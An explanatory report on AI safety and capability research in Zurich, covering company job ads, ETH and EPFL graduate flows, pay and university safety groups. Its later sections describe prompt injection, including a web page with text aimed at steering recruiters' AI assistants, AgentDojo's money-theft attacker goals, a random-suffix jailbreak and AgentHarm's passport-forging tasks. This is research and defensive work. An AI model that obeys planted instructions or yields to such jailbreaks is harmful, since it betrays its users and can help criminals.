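The cybersecurity job is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is a Zurich post in the Security team, which protects the company's AI systems and its users' trust. The engineer would "safely advance the capabilities of our models" in defensive work such as responding to attacks and fixing vulnerabilities. They would build practice environments that reward a model for solving tasks, and use them to train the models Anthropic sells.

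This work could count as safety research because a model that repairs software quickly leaves attackers, including those who use AI, with fewer weaknesses to exploit. Anthropic also limits the job to defence. But a model usually has to find and understand a flaw before it can repair it, and attackers could use the same skill. Much of the benefit also has little to do with harm from AI, since a hospital that uses Claude to fix its servers, for example, is protecting itself mainly against human criminals.

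The team's name doesn't show whether the work is safety research either. Anthropic advertised a cybersecurity job with nearly the same title in San Francisco and New York, but placed it in Horizons, the team that leads its reinforcement learning research and has contributed to every version of Claude. Anthropic wanted someone to train Claude in cybersecurity both on Horizons, which improves the models, and on Security, which protects them.

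What the engineer measures would be a better clue. Testing whether Claude could break into a company's network unaided is safety research, while testing how many bugs it repairs is a way to check progress. Anthropic's advertisement mentions "experiments and evaluations" but doesn't describe them. On balance, the job looks like capability work with a protective purpose, though someone who thinks AI-driven attacks are among the main dangers could reasonably call it safety research.

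### Where the companies put their declared safety work

The same companies advertise many jobs that are clearly about safety, mostly in London and the United States. For example, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) is a London job for an engineer who would stop Gemini from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind later offered the same role in San Francisco and Mountain View. It also advertised for a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) on its AGI team, in London in July 2026 and in San Francisco, Mountain View and New York in August.

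| Work advertised in 2026 | Cities |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AGI safety and alignment | London, San Francisco, Mountain View, New York |
| Google DeepMind: defences against severe misuse | London, San Francisco, Mountain View |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini Safety, research scientist | Zurich |
| Google DeepMind: red team for AI agents | Mountain View, New York, Zurich |
| Anthropic: alignment science | San Francisco, London |
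| Anthropic: interpretability | San Francisco |
| Anthropic: tests for dangerous capabilities (Frontier Red Team) | San Francisco |
| Anthropic: AI safety fellowships | London, Ontario, San Francisco, remote in the US |
| Anthropic: production post-training | San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Zurich |

Even within Gemini Safety, the senior jobs may be outside Zurich. In June 2026 Google DeepMind advertised the post of *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) in Mountain View or London. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a team that has some staff in Zurich and its leaders in larger offices.

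The contrast is sharper at Anthropic, which in April 2026 was looking in London for an alignment researcher and several engineers for Safeguards, the group that works against misuse of Claude. Its fellowship programme had a separate AI safety strand, but a Zurich graduate who won a place would have had to move to London or North America. City AM reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said its London staff would "own key components" of its research, including work on safe model development.

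The newer Zurich offices have declared no safety work, probably more because of who founded them than because of any decision to keep safety research out of Switzerland. The seven researchers who started those offices had worked on image and audio models at Google, and they probably hired for the kind of work they knew. If one of them had been a well-known alignment researcher, the job advertisements might look very different.

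### What papers and missing team lists leave unknown

Published papers would be better evidence than advertisements because they show finished research, but they often give the author's employer without the city. For example, the Vision Transformer paper, which five of the Zurich founders co-wrote, lists their affiliation as Google Research's Brain Team, without mentioning Zurich. Anyone counting the Zurich offices' safety papers would have to look up where each author lived at the time. Papers written with ETH or EPFL are easier to spot, but their company authors may work in London or California.

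Zurich staff probably contributed little to Google DeepMind's papers on AGI safety, since the AGI safety team recruits mainly elsewhere. Gemini Safety may not publish its work in papers at all. Google listed publications and presentations among the duties of its frontier AI researcher in Zurich, but for the Gemini Safety scientist it listed only work on the model, and a publication record was an advantage rather than a requirement. Counting papers could therefore understate Zurich's safety research relative to its capability research.

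Advertisements can also miss people in Zurich whose team has no vacancy there. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the AGI team was flexible about location, though most people would be most productive in San Francisco or London. So one or two of its researchers could live in Zurich without any advertisement mentioning the city.

None of the companies publishes who works on which team in Zurich. This leaves little uncertainty about how much safety research Anthropic does there, because its team is small and its advertised jobs are mostly about capabilities. Even if several of its roughly 20 AI developers spent half their time on safety, they would add up to only a few full-time researchers. Google's number is much less certain. Gemini Safety could have five people in Zurich or fifty, and fifty would probably make it one of the largest safety research groups in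 Switzerland.

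## How many ETH and EPFL graduates join the companies, and why?

Seven of the twelve former doctoral students of the ETH AI Center whose careers are public went to American technology companies, according to an October 2026 count by NZZ that Blick later repeated. This seems to be the only attempt to count how many Swiss AI graduates join the companies, and it covers only one fellowship programme at one of the two universities.

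### A count of twelve people

Twelve people are too few to give a reliable percentage. Seven of twelve is 58 percent, but if the twelve were a random sample of the centre's doctoral graduates, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share who join American companies would run from about 32 to 81 percent.

The twelve are not a random sample either, because NZZ could only count people whose careers are public. If the 17 doctoral students whom ETH Zurich Foundation counted at the centre in December 2021 are the ones who have since had time to finish, NZZ traced twelve and missed five. The true share would then be between 41 and 71 percent, depending on where the missing five went. Someone who joins a hedge fund or an unannounced start-up is harder to trace than someone who joins Google, so I guess the share is in the lower half of that range.

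The count also covers American technology companies that don't train frontier models, and some graduates go straight to the United States, according to Netzwoche. So anywhere from zero to seven graduates could have joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft in Zurich.

ETH opened the centre in 2020, and a doctorate there usually takes about four years, so most of the twelve probably finished in 2024 or later. That would mean two to four of them left for American companies each year. The centre advertised five to eight doctoral places for its 2025 intake.

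The centre's fellows are a small, competitively selected group among ETH's 4,300 doctoral students. They are probably among the graduates the companies most want to hire, so the share for all ETH computer scientists is likely to be lower. The count also leaves out master's graduates, who greatly outnumber doctoral graduates. Some of them could apply too. *KI-Firma Anthropic lockt in Zürich mit Löhnen von bis zu 56'000 Franken*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, reports that Anthropic's Zurich advertisements in spring 2026 asked for a bachelor's degree, strong programming skills and experience with large AI systems.

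Anthropic cannot have hired many ETH or EPFL graduates yet. Roughly ten AI developers joined its Zurich team in the six months to autumn 2026, so even if all of them had come straight from the two universities, it would be hiring only about twenty graduates a year. The real rate is probably much lower, because few new graduates have worked with large AI systems. Google could be hiring far more, but it does not publish the number.

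There also seems to be no count from an earlier period to compare this one with. ETH graduates were joining Google in Zurich long before OpenAI and Anthropic arrived. If seven of twelve comparable graduates had also gone to American companies in 2015, the new offices would have changed which company graduates joined but not how many left public research.

### Krause's worry about sovereignty

Andreas Krause has said that a large share of the centre's graduates move to big technology companies. His remark and NZZ's count are mostly about the same few people, so together they are only slightly better evidence than either alone. Krause also knows graduates whose careers are not public, but "a large share" could mean 40 percent or 70 percent.

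Krause also called the trend a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty. One fear is that political or commercial interests could cut off access to foreign AI services, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* explains. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 makes this fear realistic.

Keeping the graduates might not solve the problem. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a set of slides for the Swiss IT industry association Swico, Marcel Salathé (2026) called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world, but said that it does not compare with commercial models because of limited resources and legal constraints. He is a professor at EPFL, which helped to build Apertus, so he had no reason to understate its quality. If he is right, the seven graduates could have improved Apertus, but they would have faced the same limits on computing power and presumably on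 training data.

On the other hand, people are a resource too, and expertise in building large models is scarce. When ETH and EPFL founded their national institute in 2024, they cited estimates that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to develop very large models, according to PCtipp's *ETH Zürich und EPFL vertiefen Zusammenarbeit für die KI in der Schweiz*. That number must have grown since, but a team that trains a model like Apertus relies on a handful of people who have done it before, and losing two of them could delay the next version by months. The scarcity also makes anyone who learns to build large models on Apertus very attractive to frontier companies.

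Daniel Naeff, the centre's head of innovation and entrepreneurship, sounds less worried than Krause. In *Greater Zurich's AI surge*, he described the arrival of top AI companies as a sign of the region's strength and called for more investment in "both global collaboration and homegrown strength". He was writing for the agency that recruits foreign companies to Zurich, so a complaint about those companies would have been out of place. His position is still compatible with Krause's, since someone can welcome the offices and also think that Switzerland should spend more on its own AI.

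### What is known about EPFL

All of NZZ's specific evidence is about ETH. Netzwoche and Blick mention EPFL among the universities whose students the companies are courting, but neither gives a figure for it.

EPFL surveyed its class of 2022 a year after graduation. Of the master's graduates in Switzerland who had not gone on to a doctorate, 91.9 percent were employed or self-employed (EPFL, 2024). This is an employment rate, not the share of graduates who stayed in the country, and it was almost the same for graduates in all countries combined, at 91.1 percent.

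EPFL's 2022 master's graduates needed an average of 9.2 weeks and 13 applications to find a job, so the typical graduate did not have several Silicon Valley offers to choose from. But the average covers every subject from civil engineering to chemistry, and machine learning graduates may have had a very different experience. The class of 2022 also looked for work about two years before OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich.

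The other large survey, by EPFL's alumni organisation, is older still. It ran in December 2021 and January 2022, reached 25,655 people who had graduated between 1980 and 2019, and received 3,288 complete answers, about one in eight. It is useful for comparing salaries, but it cannot show where people who earned a doctorate in AI in 2025 went.

The Zurich offices are probably less attractive to EPFL students than to ETH students. Lausanne is about two hours from Zurich by train, so EPFL students meet the companies' staff less often. Since they would have to move for a job in Zurich anyway, they may also consider London or Paris. This is a guess, though, and an EPFL graduate who specialises in language models would presumably receive the same offers as one from ETH.

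### National figures

The Federal Statistical Office surveys everyone who graduates from a Swiss university in an even-numbered year, so it leaves out the graduates of 2025, the first full year in which OpenAI and Anthropic could recruit in Zurich. The class of 2026 will be the first to have had the new offices open for most of their degree. But the survey's findings usually cover topics such as pay and employment, and would not show who works for Google.

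For *Job Situation of ETH Alumni*, ETH's economic research institute KOF surveyed alumni together with the alumni association and the employer-rating site kununu. The survey covered topics such as leadership positions and differences between women and men. The answers date from November 2019 to January 2020, before the ETH AI Center existed.

Switzerland ranks first for AI talent density in the 2026 Stanford AI Index, but its lead over Singapore is negligible. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the index, puts both countries at about 110 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants. GGBA's *Switzerland tops the 2026 Stanford AI Index for AI talent density* (2026) gives the Swiss figure as 110.5. GGBA promotes western Switzerland to foreign companies, but its figure closely matches the one in the index.

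Switzerland has about 1.7 times as many AI researchers relative to its population as the United States, slightly below the factor of two that Swissinfo reports. The ratio uses a US density of about 65 per 100,000 people, based on the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that Zeki, whose data the index uses, counted there in 2025, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

The index is also the usual source for the claim that Switzerland gains AI talent from abroad. Swissinfo calls the country a net importer of such talent and one of the top five destinations for AI researchers, but does not give a source for this. A second measure in the index uses LinkedIn data to track where AI professionals move. Pillai's *UAE Ranks Second Globally for AI Talent Migration* reports that the United Arab Emirates came second in the world on that measure in 2025, ahead of Switzerland, Singapore and Australia.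 ThePrint reports that India had the largest net outflow of any country in the index's dataset.

If Switzerland is a net importer of researchers, NZZ's talk of losing the best minds to other countries is wrong about the total but could still be right about the graduates. If 100 people with Swiss doctorates emigrated in a year and 300 researchers arrived from abroad, Switzerland would gain 200 people overall, even if it had lost everyone it trained. If all 300 worked for Google, the universities would be worse off while the national figures improved.

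Publications are another rough check on the health of Swiss research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits Switzerland with seven of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, about as many as Germany, which has more than nine times the population. The index counts a paper for every country where an author has an affiliation, so a paper by one ETH author and ten American colleagues counts in full for Switzerland, and a paper by Google staff in Zurich might too. The figure predates the new offices and shows that Swiss AI research was strong when they arrived, after two decades of Google hiring in the same city. This is some reason to doubt that company recruiting alone ruins a university.

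### Pay

In spring 2026, Anthropic advertised jobs in Zurich for AI engineers and researchers at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year, as the Tages-Anzeiger first reported. When Anthropic advertised again in the autumn, it did not publish salaries for the Zurich jobs, according to Blick.

The table compares that range with other salaries. The figure for all engineers comes from *Careers after bachelor's degree Computer Science*, a page by ZHAW, Zurich's university of applied sciences, and the average for AI engineers from the job portal Swissdevjobs. Blick converted the New York salary from dollars.

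| Job | Francs a year | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI engineers and researchers in Zurich | 280,000–680,000 | Spring 2026 | Blick |
| Anthropic, developer in New York without management duties | 254,000–321,000 | Autumn 2026 | Blick |
| EPFL alumni, median | 120,000–140,000 | Winter 2021–22 | EPFL Alumni |
| Engineers in Switzerland, median | 122,000 | 2025 | ZHAW |
| AI engineers in Switzerland, average | About 113,600 | Spring 2026 | Watson |
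| EPFL master's graduates in private companies, average | 88,753 | Class of 2022, a year after graduating | EPFL |
| ETH AI Center doctoral fellows, first to third year | 72,800–83,200 | 2025 intake | ETH AI Center's advertisement |

The bottom of Anthropic's pay range is more than three times what a fellow at the ETH AI Center earns in their third year. ETH pays postdoctoral researchers more than doctoral students, and new professors more still, but its public salary scales leave little room to match a company's offer.

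Blick reports that Anthropic pays almost six times the Swiss average, but this uses the top of the salary range, which few people will earn. Watson cites industry experts who say that such positions are extremely demanding and often come with a heavy workload. A new doctoral graduate would probably start near the bottom, at about two and a half times the Swiss average for AI engineers. Salaries in New York support this, since Anthropic offers developers without management duties there at most 321,000 francs.

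Salary figures also leave out shares. Blick reports that Anthropic offers stock packages at some locations, but doesn't say whether Zurich is one of them. Anthropic had just gone public by November 2026, and Blick called its stock market debut brilliant. Shares in a listed company are easier to sell than shares in a private one, so the pay gap between the companies and the universities may have widened that autumn without any change in salaries.

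Public money could close the pay gap for only a few people. The ETH Board's grant to the Swiss AI Initiative averages 5 million francs a year, enough to pay 17 researchers at Anthropic's lowest Zurich salary or seven at its highest.

Graduates who do a doctorate have already shown that they care about more than money. A first-year fellow at the ETH AI Center earns about 16,000 francs less than the average EPFL master's graduate in a private company. Many people would accept that to do research for a few years, but staying at the university after the doctorate could mean giving up well over 150,000 francs a year. That is a much harder choice, particularly for someone who wants to buy a flat in Zurich.

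Still, nobody seems to have asked the seven graduates why they left. The current and former DeepMind employees who mentioned cash-heavy offers were explaining why people who already earned industry salaries moved between companies. Pay very likely matters to new graduates too, but the salaries alone do not show how many would have stayed in public research for, say, 150,000 francs.

People who join these companies also seem unlikely to leave soon. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3, according to Zeki's worldwide figures in Fortune (2026). These ratios partly reflect growth, since a company that doubles its staff in a year will have a high ratio even if many people leave. But they show little sign so far of experienced researchers leaving Anthropic for places such as ETH.

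### Computing power and frontier models

Some graduates might leave even if the universities matched company pay, because companies have far more computing power. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to about 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Alps supercomputer has a little over 10,000 chips of roughly that class, well under a tenth of one percent of the total. Alps is large for a public research centre, but its users have to share it among many projects.

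If the Swiss AI Initiative divided its first grant of 10 million GPU hours evenly among its 800 researchers, each would get 12,500 hours, or one chip for about seventeen months. That is enough for a doctoral student to do good work, such as adapting an existing model to medical texts, but not to train a large model from scratch. By contrast, Anthropic's pre-training job in Zurich included training runs on thousands of chips.

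Apertus got a large share of the initiative's computing hours, which gives a few people in Switzerland experience that most universities cannot offer. But only a limited number of people can work on one model, and a student who wants to try a risky new design at the same scale would have to wait for a free slot.

Some research also requires access to frontier models. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the training code, parameter count or training data size for several of their most expensive systems. A graduate who wants to know how a change in the training data affects such a model can find out inside the company but hardly anywhere else, and higher pay at ETH would not change that.

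Smaller models are enough for many other questions. Stanford HAI says, for example, that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected the training data carefully. "Comparable" is somewhat generous, since in the same chapter's comparison on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, an OLMo 3 model scored 78.1 percent and the others scored between 91.3 and 95.7. But a university that could build models nearly as good as the leading ones by using better data instead of more chips would have an interesting problem to offer its graduates.

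Universities also attract graduates because their researchers publish. In 2024, universities produced 68.1 percent of the AI publications whose authors had a known affiliation, and companies produced 11.5 percent. Companies also accounted for six of the 100 most-cited publications of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier, perhaps because they publish less of what they find. Graduates who want to be known for their ideas therefore have a reason to stay at a university, though wanting to build the most capable systems is a reason to leave. NZZ's count would include those who leave, but it would include those who stay only if they had public career pages.

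### Work permits

Graduates who are EU citizens have a right to work in Switzerland under the agreement on free movement. Graduates from India, China or the United States need an employer to apply for a work permit for them, and the federal government limits the number of permits each year.

Under the Foreign Nationals and Integration Act, foreign graduates of Swiss universities may stay for six months after their degree to look for work. Employers normally have to show that they found no suitable candidate in Switzerland or the EU, but the law waives this requirement for these graduates if the job is of high scientific or economic interest. An AI research job at a large company would have a good chance of meeting that condition.

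The permit rules probably favour the large companies. Google's legal department handles permits routinely, while a start-up with four employees may never have applied for one, and six months is a short time to learn. A graduate from outside the EU who wants to stay in Zurich therefore has a reason unrelated to the work itself to choose a big employer. ETH can offer the same security with a postdoctoral post, but only for a few years. The number of graduates who decide for this reason is unknown.

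American visa policy pushes in the same direction. The number of AI specialists moving to the United States fell 80 percent in a single year, bringing the total decline since 2017 to 89 percent, according to Stanford HAI. If both figures are right, the inflow was still about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the decline happened in that one year.

For an Indian ETH graduate who would once have gone to California, a job at Google in Zurich may now be the obvious alternative. If she takes it, Switzerland keeps a trained researcher, so counting her as a loss to the country would be wrong. It would also be wrong to assume that she would otherwise have stayed at ETH, because she might have gone to London.

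### Student clubs and hackathons

The companies get to know students long before they graduate. They offer internships and mentors and pay for some research at ETH. Google, for example, donated to the ETH AI Center in 2026. NZZ also reported that Google uses a student club, GDG on Campus Zurich, to recruit students at meetings and hackathons, where teams build a program in a day or two. The club says on its website that it is part of the global Google Developer Group.

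Similar events bring students into the offices. ZHAW reports that its AI centre took part in an "Agentic Hackathon with ETH at Google Zurich". Students who attend meet engineers and learn what the company is looking for, and Google sees how they work with others, which grades would not show. According to Blick, Nvidia also wants closer ties with ETH, EPFL and the University of Zurich.

It is hard to say how much student clubs and hackathons affect where graduates work. Students who join a Google developer club are probably already interested in working for Google, so the club might have changed little even if many members later took jobs there. The events may matter more for students who have not decided. Someone who likes research but has never considered a company could leave a hackathon with an invitation to apply for an internship, and a professor who wants to keep her would then have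 to compete with people she knows and an office she has seen. A university laboratory could run a hackathon too, and it would cost little compared with Anthropic's salaries.

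## Who does independent safety research in Switzerland, and where do its people go?

The best-known independent safety research in Switzerland comes from a few university groups, including those led by Florian Tramèr and Martin Vechev at ETH and Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL. Much of their safety work is about attacks on AI systems and defenses against them.

Public information shows the current jobs of 22 people who have left these groups or have taken an outside job while finishing a doctorate. Only one works for a frontier AI company. But 19 of the 22 come from Vechev's group, and several of those left years before OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich.

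### Florian Tramèr's group at ETH

According to his CV, Tramèr studied at EPFL, earned his doctorate at Stanford, spent a year as visiting faculty at Google Brain in Zurich and joined ETH in 2022. A count of researchers lost to Switzerland would have included him as an emigrant in 2016, and might have included him again in 2021 for moving to a company. He now runs one of the country's main safety groups. Google may not deserve credit for that, since he could have taken the ETH post without spending a year there.

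Florian Tramer studies the worst-case behaviour of large language models, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. He asks what a determined attacker could make a model do, which can be very different from what it does for an ordinary user. In Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer*, he says that AI systems can go from nearly useless to widely deployed in a short time, so researchers should look for severe threats before they appear.

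Many of the group's recent papers concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of, say, an email as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction from the user. Javier Rando, a doctoral student in the group, has a harmless example on his website, *Javier Rando*. A section addressed to language models praises him lavishly and recommends him for any job in AI, and he asks readers to tell him if it works on a chatbot. If the text led a recruiter's AI assistant to rank Rando first, the recruiter would be mildly embarrassed, but planted text that told the assistant to forward the recruiter's emails could do much more harm.

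Debenedetti built AgentDojo in 2024 with five colleagues, including Tramèr, to evaluate how well AI agents withstand instructions hidden in the output of their tools (*Edoardo Debenedetti*). They simulated an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and wrote 97 tasks that a user might give an agent there, such as paying a bill.

They then wrote goals for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which makes 144 tests, and the four environments have 629 in total. After each test, a program checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. An attacker could fool a language model judge with the same trick, although using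 one would have been easier.

Debenedetti and his co-authors reported in the AgentDojo paper that the agents of 2024 solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases, and adding a separate detector for planted instructions reduced this to 8 percent. Some of this apparent safety came from incompetence, since an agent that cannot complete its user's task probably cannot complete an attacker's either. Today's agents are much more capable, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to how they would perform, but other researchers can run the same tests on new models.

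The group has since tried to prevent prompt injection altogether. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which Debenedetti wrote with Tramèr and several Google researchers, describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. The text can fill gaps in the plan, such as the date of a meeting, but cannot add a step to it. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's email. Debenedetti says that this provides security guarantees, which a detector that catches most attacks cannot. CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of system without the defence. Many companies would accept that loss for a bank's agent, but perhaps not for an agent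 doing low-risk work.

AgentDojo is independent of the frontier companies, but four of its six authors, including Tramèr, had a role in Invariant Labs, a Zurich start-up that sold protection for AI agents. Such a company benefits if agents look vulnerable. The authors published their code, so anyone can check whether they made the attacks too easy.

The group also depends heavily on money from outside Switzerland. Tramèr lists six grants for 2024, from Schmidt Sciences, FAR AI, the AI Safety Fund, Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed and the Foresight Institute. Since joining ETH, he lists one grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which distributes federal research money. It was a project grant in 2023. He doesn't give the amounts, so the Swiss grant could be larger than several of the others combined. Most of these funders are foundations or charities with an interest in AI safety,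 but the AI Safety Fund received some of its initial funding from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Martin Vechev's group at ETH

Vechev's group, the SRI Lab, works on much more than safety. Its older projects include Silq, a programming language for quantum computers that the lab announced on its website. Vechev also founded INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that his group often works with.

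His group's most relevant project for governments is COMPL-AI, which it built with INSAIT and LatticeFlow, a company that came out of the group. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be robust, fair and transparent, among other things, but an engineer cannot test a model for "fairness" without a definition. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov, Staab and colleagues, 2024) translates the Act's broad principles into technical requirements and matches each one with existing tests. For example, a robust model has to give the same answer when a user misspells a word or rephrases the question. Each test produces a score between 0 and 1.

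They tested twelve well-known language models this way and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters reported in October 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, at 0.89. On individual measures, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.46 on discriminatory output, and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored only 0.42 on resistance to hijacked prompts, an attack similar to prompt injection.

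A high COMPL-AI score does not mean that a model complies with the EU AI Act, because a court may read the Act differently and developers can train a model to do well on published tests. Guldimann and his colleagues also found that some of the available tests were poor. Even so, a regulator checking a model could start with COMPL-AI's list of tests, and Switzerland would need something similar if it passed its own AI law.

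The group has since studied the security of programs that AI models write. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler, Chibotaru and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing the server side of a web application, the part that handles passwords and stored data. Its 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers checked whether each program worked, then attacked it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program 62 percent of the time. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. Careless code can cause harm without a malicious user or a disobedient model, and companies now use AI to write so much code that this problem may affect more people than jailbreaks do.

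### Nicolas Flammarion's group and others

Flammarion works on machine learning, statistics and optimisation, the mathematics of how training finds good settings for a model. EPFL's *Nicolas Flammarion* describes robustness as one aim of his research, and he teaches general courses on machine learning and optimisation. Only some of his group's output is therefore safety research. The Schmidt Sciences foundation supports him through a programme on trustworthy AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion*, and he received a Trust & Safety research award from Google in 2024. (The foundation's website gives the location of both EPFL and ETH as the USA, so a count of its grantees by country could miss the Swiss ones.)

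The group helped build JailbreakBench with Tramèr's group and several American researchers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Researchers had been testing jailbreaks on different requests and by different standards of success, so nobody could compare their success rates. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests, such as asking for help with fraud, and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. The harmless requests identify models that resist jailbreaks by refusing everything. The project also set common rules for judging answers and published the prompts that worked.

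Comparing attacks under the same rules greatly changed how safe some models looked. Three of the four attacks in the first comparison got harmful answers from Meta's Llama 2 for at most 3 percent of the requests. The fourth, which Flammarion's group had developed, succeeded for about 90 percent. It adds a string of characters to a prewritten prompt and repeatedly changes them at random, keeping each change that makes the model more likely to start its answer with a word like "Sure".

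Maksym Andriushchenko, who finished his doctorate with Flammarion in 2024, went on to lead *AgentHarm* (2024) with colleagues from the British government's AI Security Institute and other organisations. They wrote 110 harmful tasks that take an agent several steps, such as finding a passport forger on the dark web and then ordering a fake passport. Leading models complied with many of these requests without any jailbreak. *AgentHarm* was partly a product of EPFL training, but it benefited the British institute, which tests AI models, at least as much as it benefited Switzerland.

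A few other groups also do some safety research. Javier Abad, a doctoral student in Fanny Yang's group at ETH and a fellow of the ETH AI Center, works on privacy and on the alignment and safety of language models. During his doctorate he also worked on image generation at Apple and post-training at Google DeepMind. He would count as a safety researcher for his research topic and as a capability researcher for his work at Apple, even within the same year.

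### How the Apertus team tests its own model

Apertus gives Swiss researchers a large model whose training they can examine from start to finish. It also means ETH and EPFL now have to answer the same safety questions they ask companies.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) combine standard safety tests with manual tests before release and evaluation by outsiders. The manual tests cover nine kinds of harm: weapons of mass destruction, insurgency, influence operations, sexual abuse, cyberattacks, prompt injection through several media, disinformation, bad health advice and defamation of private individuals. Prompt injection is a bigger concern in this version because Apertus now accepts images and sound, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a photograph as well as in an email. The team also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

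Manual tests are worth the trouble because automatic ones can mislead. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, has an appendix on problems the team found in existing tools for evaluating safety and security. If a model agrees to help but gives useless instructions, a program that looks only for refusals would count the answer as dangerous, while a person reading it can notice that the instructions wouldn't work. However, manual tests cover fewer cases, and the results depend on who is reading.

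The team also trains the model on a published charter, a list of principles for its behaviour. Xu and colleagues ran a separate stage of charter training only for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters; the larger has 70 billion. Both models also had general training on preferred answers, so the larger one has had some safety training, but outsiders should test the two separately.

Apertus is independent of the AI companies, but its developers still choose most of the safety tests for their own model, as Google does with Gemini. However, anybody can download Apertus, repeat the tests and publish the results without asking ETH. The team also released the versions of the model saved after each major stage of training. A doctoral student could use them to find out whether a particular stage made the model more likely to help with a cyberattack, which nobody outside Google can do with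 Gemini.

Because the model is open, anyone can download its files and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the team cannot take back downloaded copies. The team makes users agree to rules on acceptable use before downloading, which also lets it send them updates, but a person who wants to misuse the model can simply click "agree". The model's refusals therefore matter less than the knowledge it contains. Apertus is still much weaker than the leading commercial models, so a criminal would probably choose a different one, but this protection will shrink if the team catches up.

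### The Zurich security firms

Several people from these groups started companies instead of joining one. SRI Lab's *thesis topics* lists four ETH spin-offs where master's students can write their theses: LatticeFlow (robust AI), Invariant Labs (safe and secure AI agents), LogicStar (agents that write code), and NetFabric (computer systems). Only the first two are clearly about safety. Lakera, another Zurich firm, sells protection against prompt injection and is known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password.

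| Firm | Business | Connection to the university groups | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | Finding flaws in software with AI | Spin-off from Vechev's group | Snyk, 2020 |
| Invariant Labs | Security for AI agents | Vechev and Tramèr were advisers | Snyk, June 2025 |
| Lakera | Protection for products that use language models | Same field, no spin-off from these groups | Check Point, September 2025 |
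| LatticeFlow | Testing AI systems for robustness and compliance | Spin-off from Vechev's group | None known |

Snyk is an American company that sells security tools to programmers, and Check Point is an Israeli security company. Neither trains frontier models. Three of the four firms are therefore now under foreign control, but no frontier company with a Zurich office bought any of them.

It is less clear whether LatticeFlow will stay independent. SRI Lab announced the company's first funding, 2.8 million dollars, some years ago, and a March 2026 copy of the lab's alumni page listed two former members as still running LatticeFlow. But the page is evidently slow to reflect changes in ownership, because it listed another former member as an executive at Invariant Labs nine months after Snyk announced its purchase of that company.

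Selling a company abroad can have the same effect as losing a researcher, because the new owner decides what the team works on and whether to publish. The sale can also pay for the next company. After buying DeepCode, Snyk made one of its founders head of AI, and he later co-founded LogicStar in Zurich. LogicStar's *Our background* lists another DeepCode founder and Vechev on the team. They could have moved to California with the proceeds, but they started again in Zurich.

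Their new company, however, makes agents that write and repair code. This work is useful and may make software more secure, but most of it is not safety research. Any count of start-ups would make a founder who returned to Zurich but left safety research look like a success.

The professors are closely involved in these companies. Andreas Krause, who warned about graduates moving to big technology companies, co-founded LatticeFlow, according to INSAIT's *Prof. Andreas Krause*. LatticeFlow and Google may want to hire the same people. That doesn't make his warning wrong, since a small Swiss firm whose founders teach at ETH has much closer ties to public research than Google does. But co-founding a firm suggests that he would not see every graduate who leaves a university for a company as a loss.

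### Where the doctoral graduates went

SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* lists 19 former doctoral students and postdocs with their current jobs. The page is undated, but a copy from March 2026 exists. Tramèr's group lists its current members, two of whom have announced jobs outside ETH while finishing their doctorates. EPFL names four people who completed doctorates with Flammarion between 2024 and 2026 but does not list where they work. According to his website, Andriushchenko now leads a research group in Tübingen, Germany.

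The table adds a comparison group, EPFL's Laboratory for Information and Inference Systems (LIONS), which works mainly on the theory of machine learning. The table covers the twelve most recent graduates listed in EPFL's *Alumni PhD students*. Each person appears once, under their main job outside the group if they have several.

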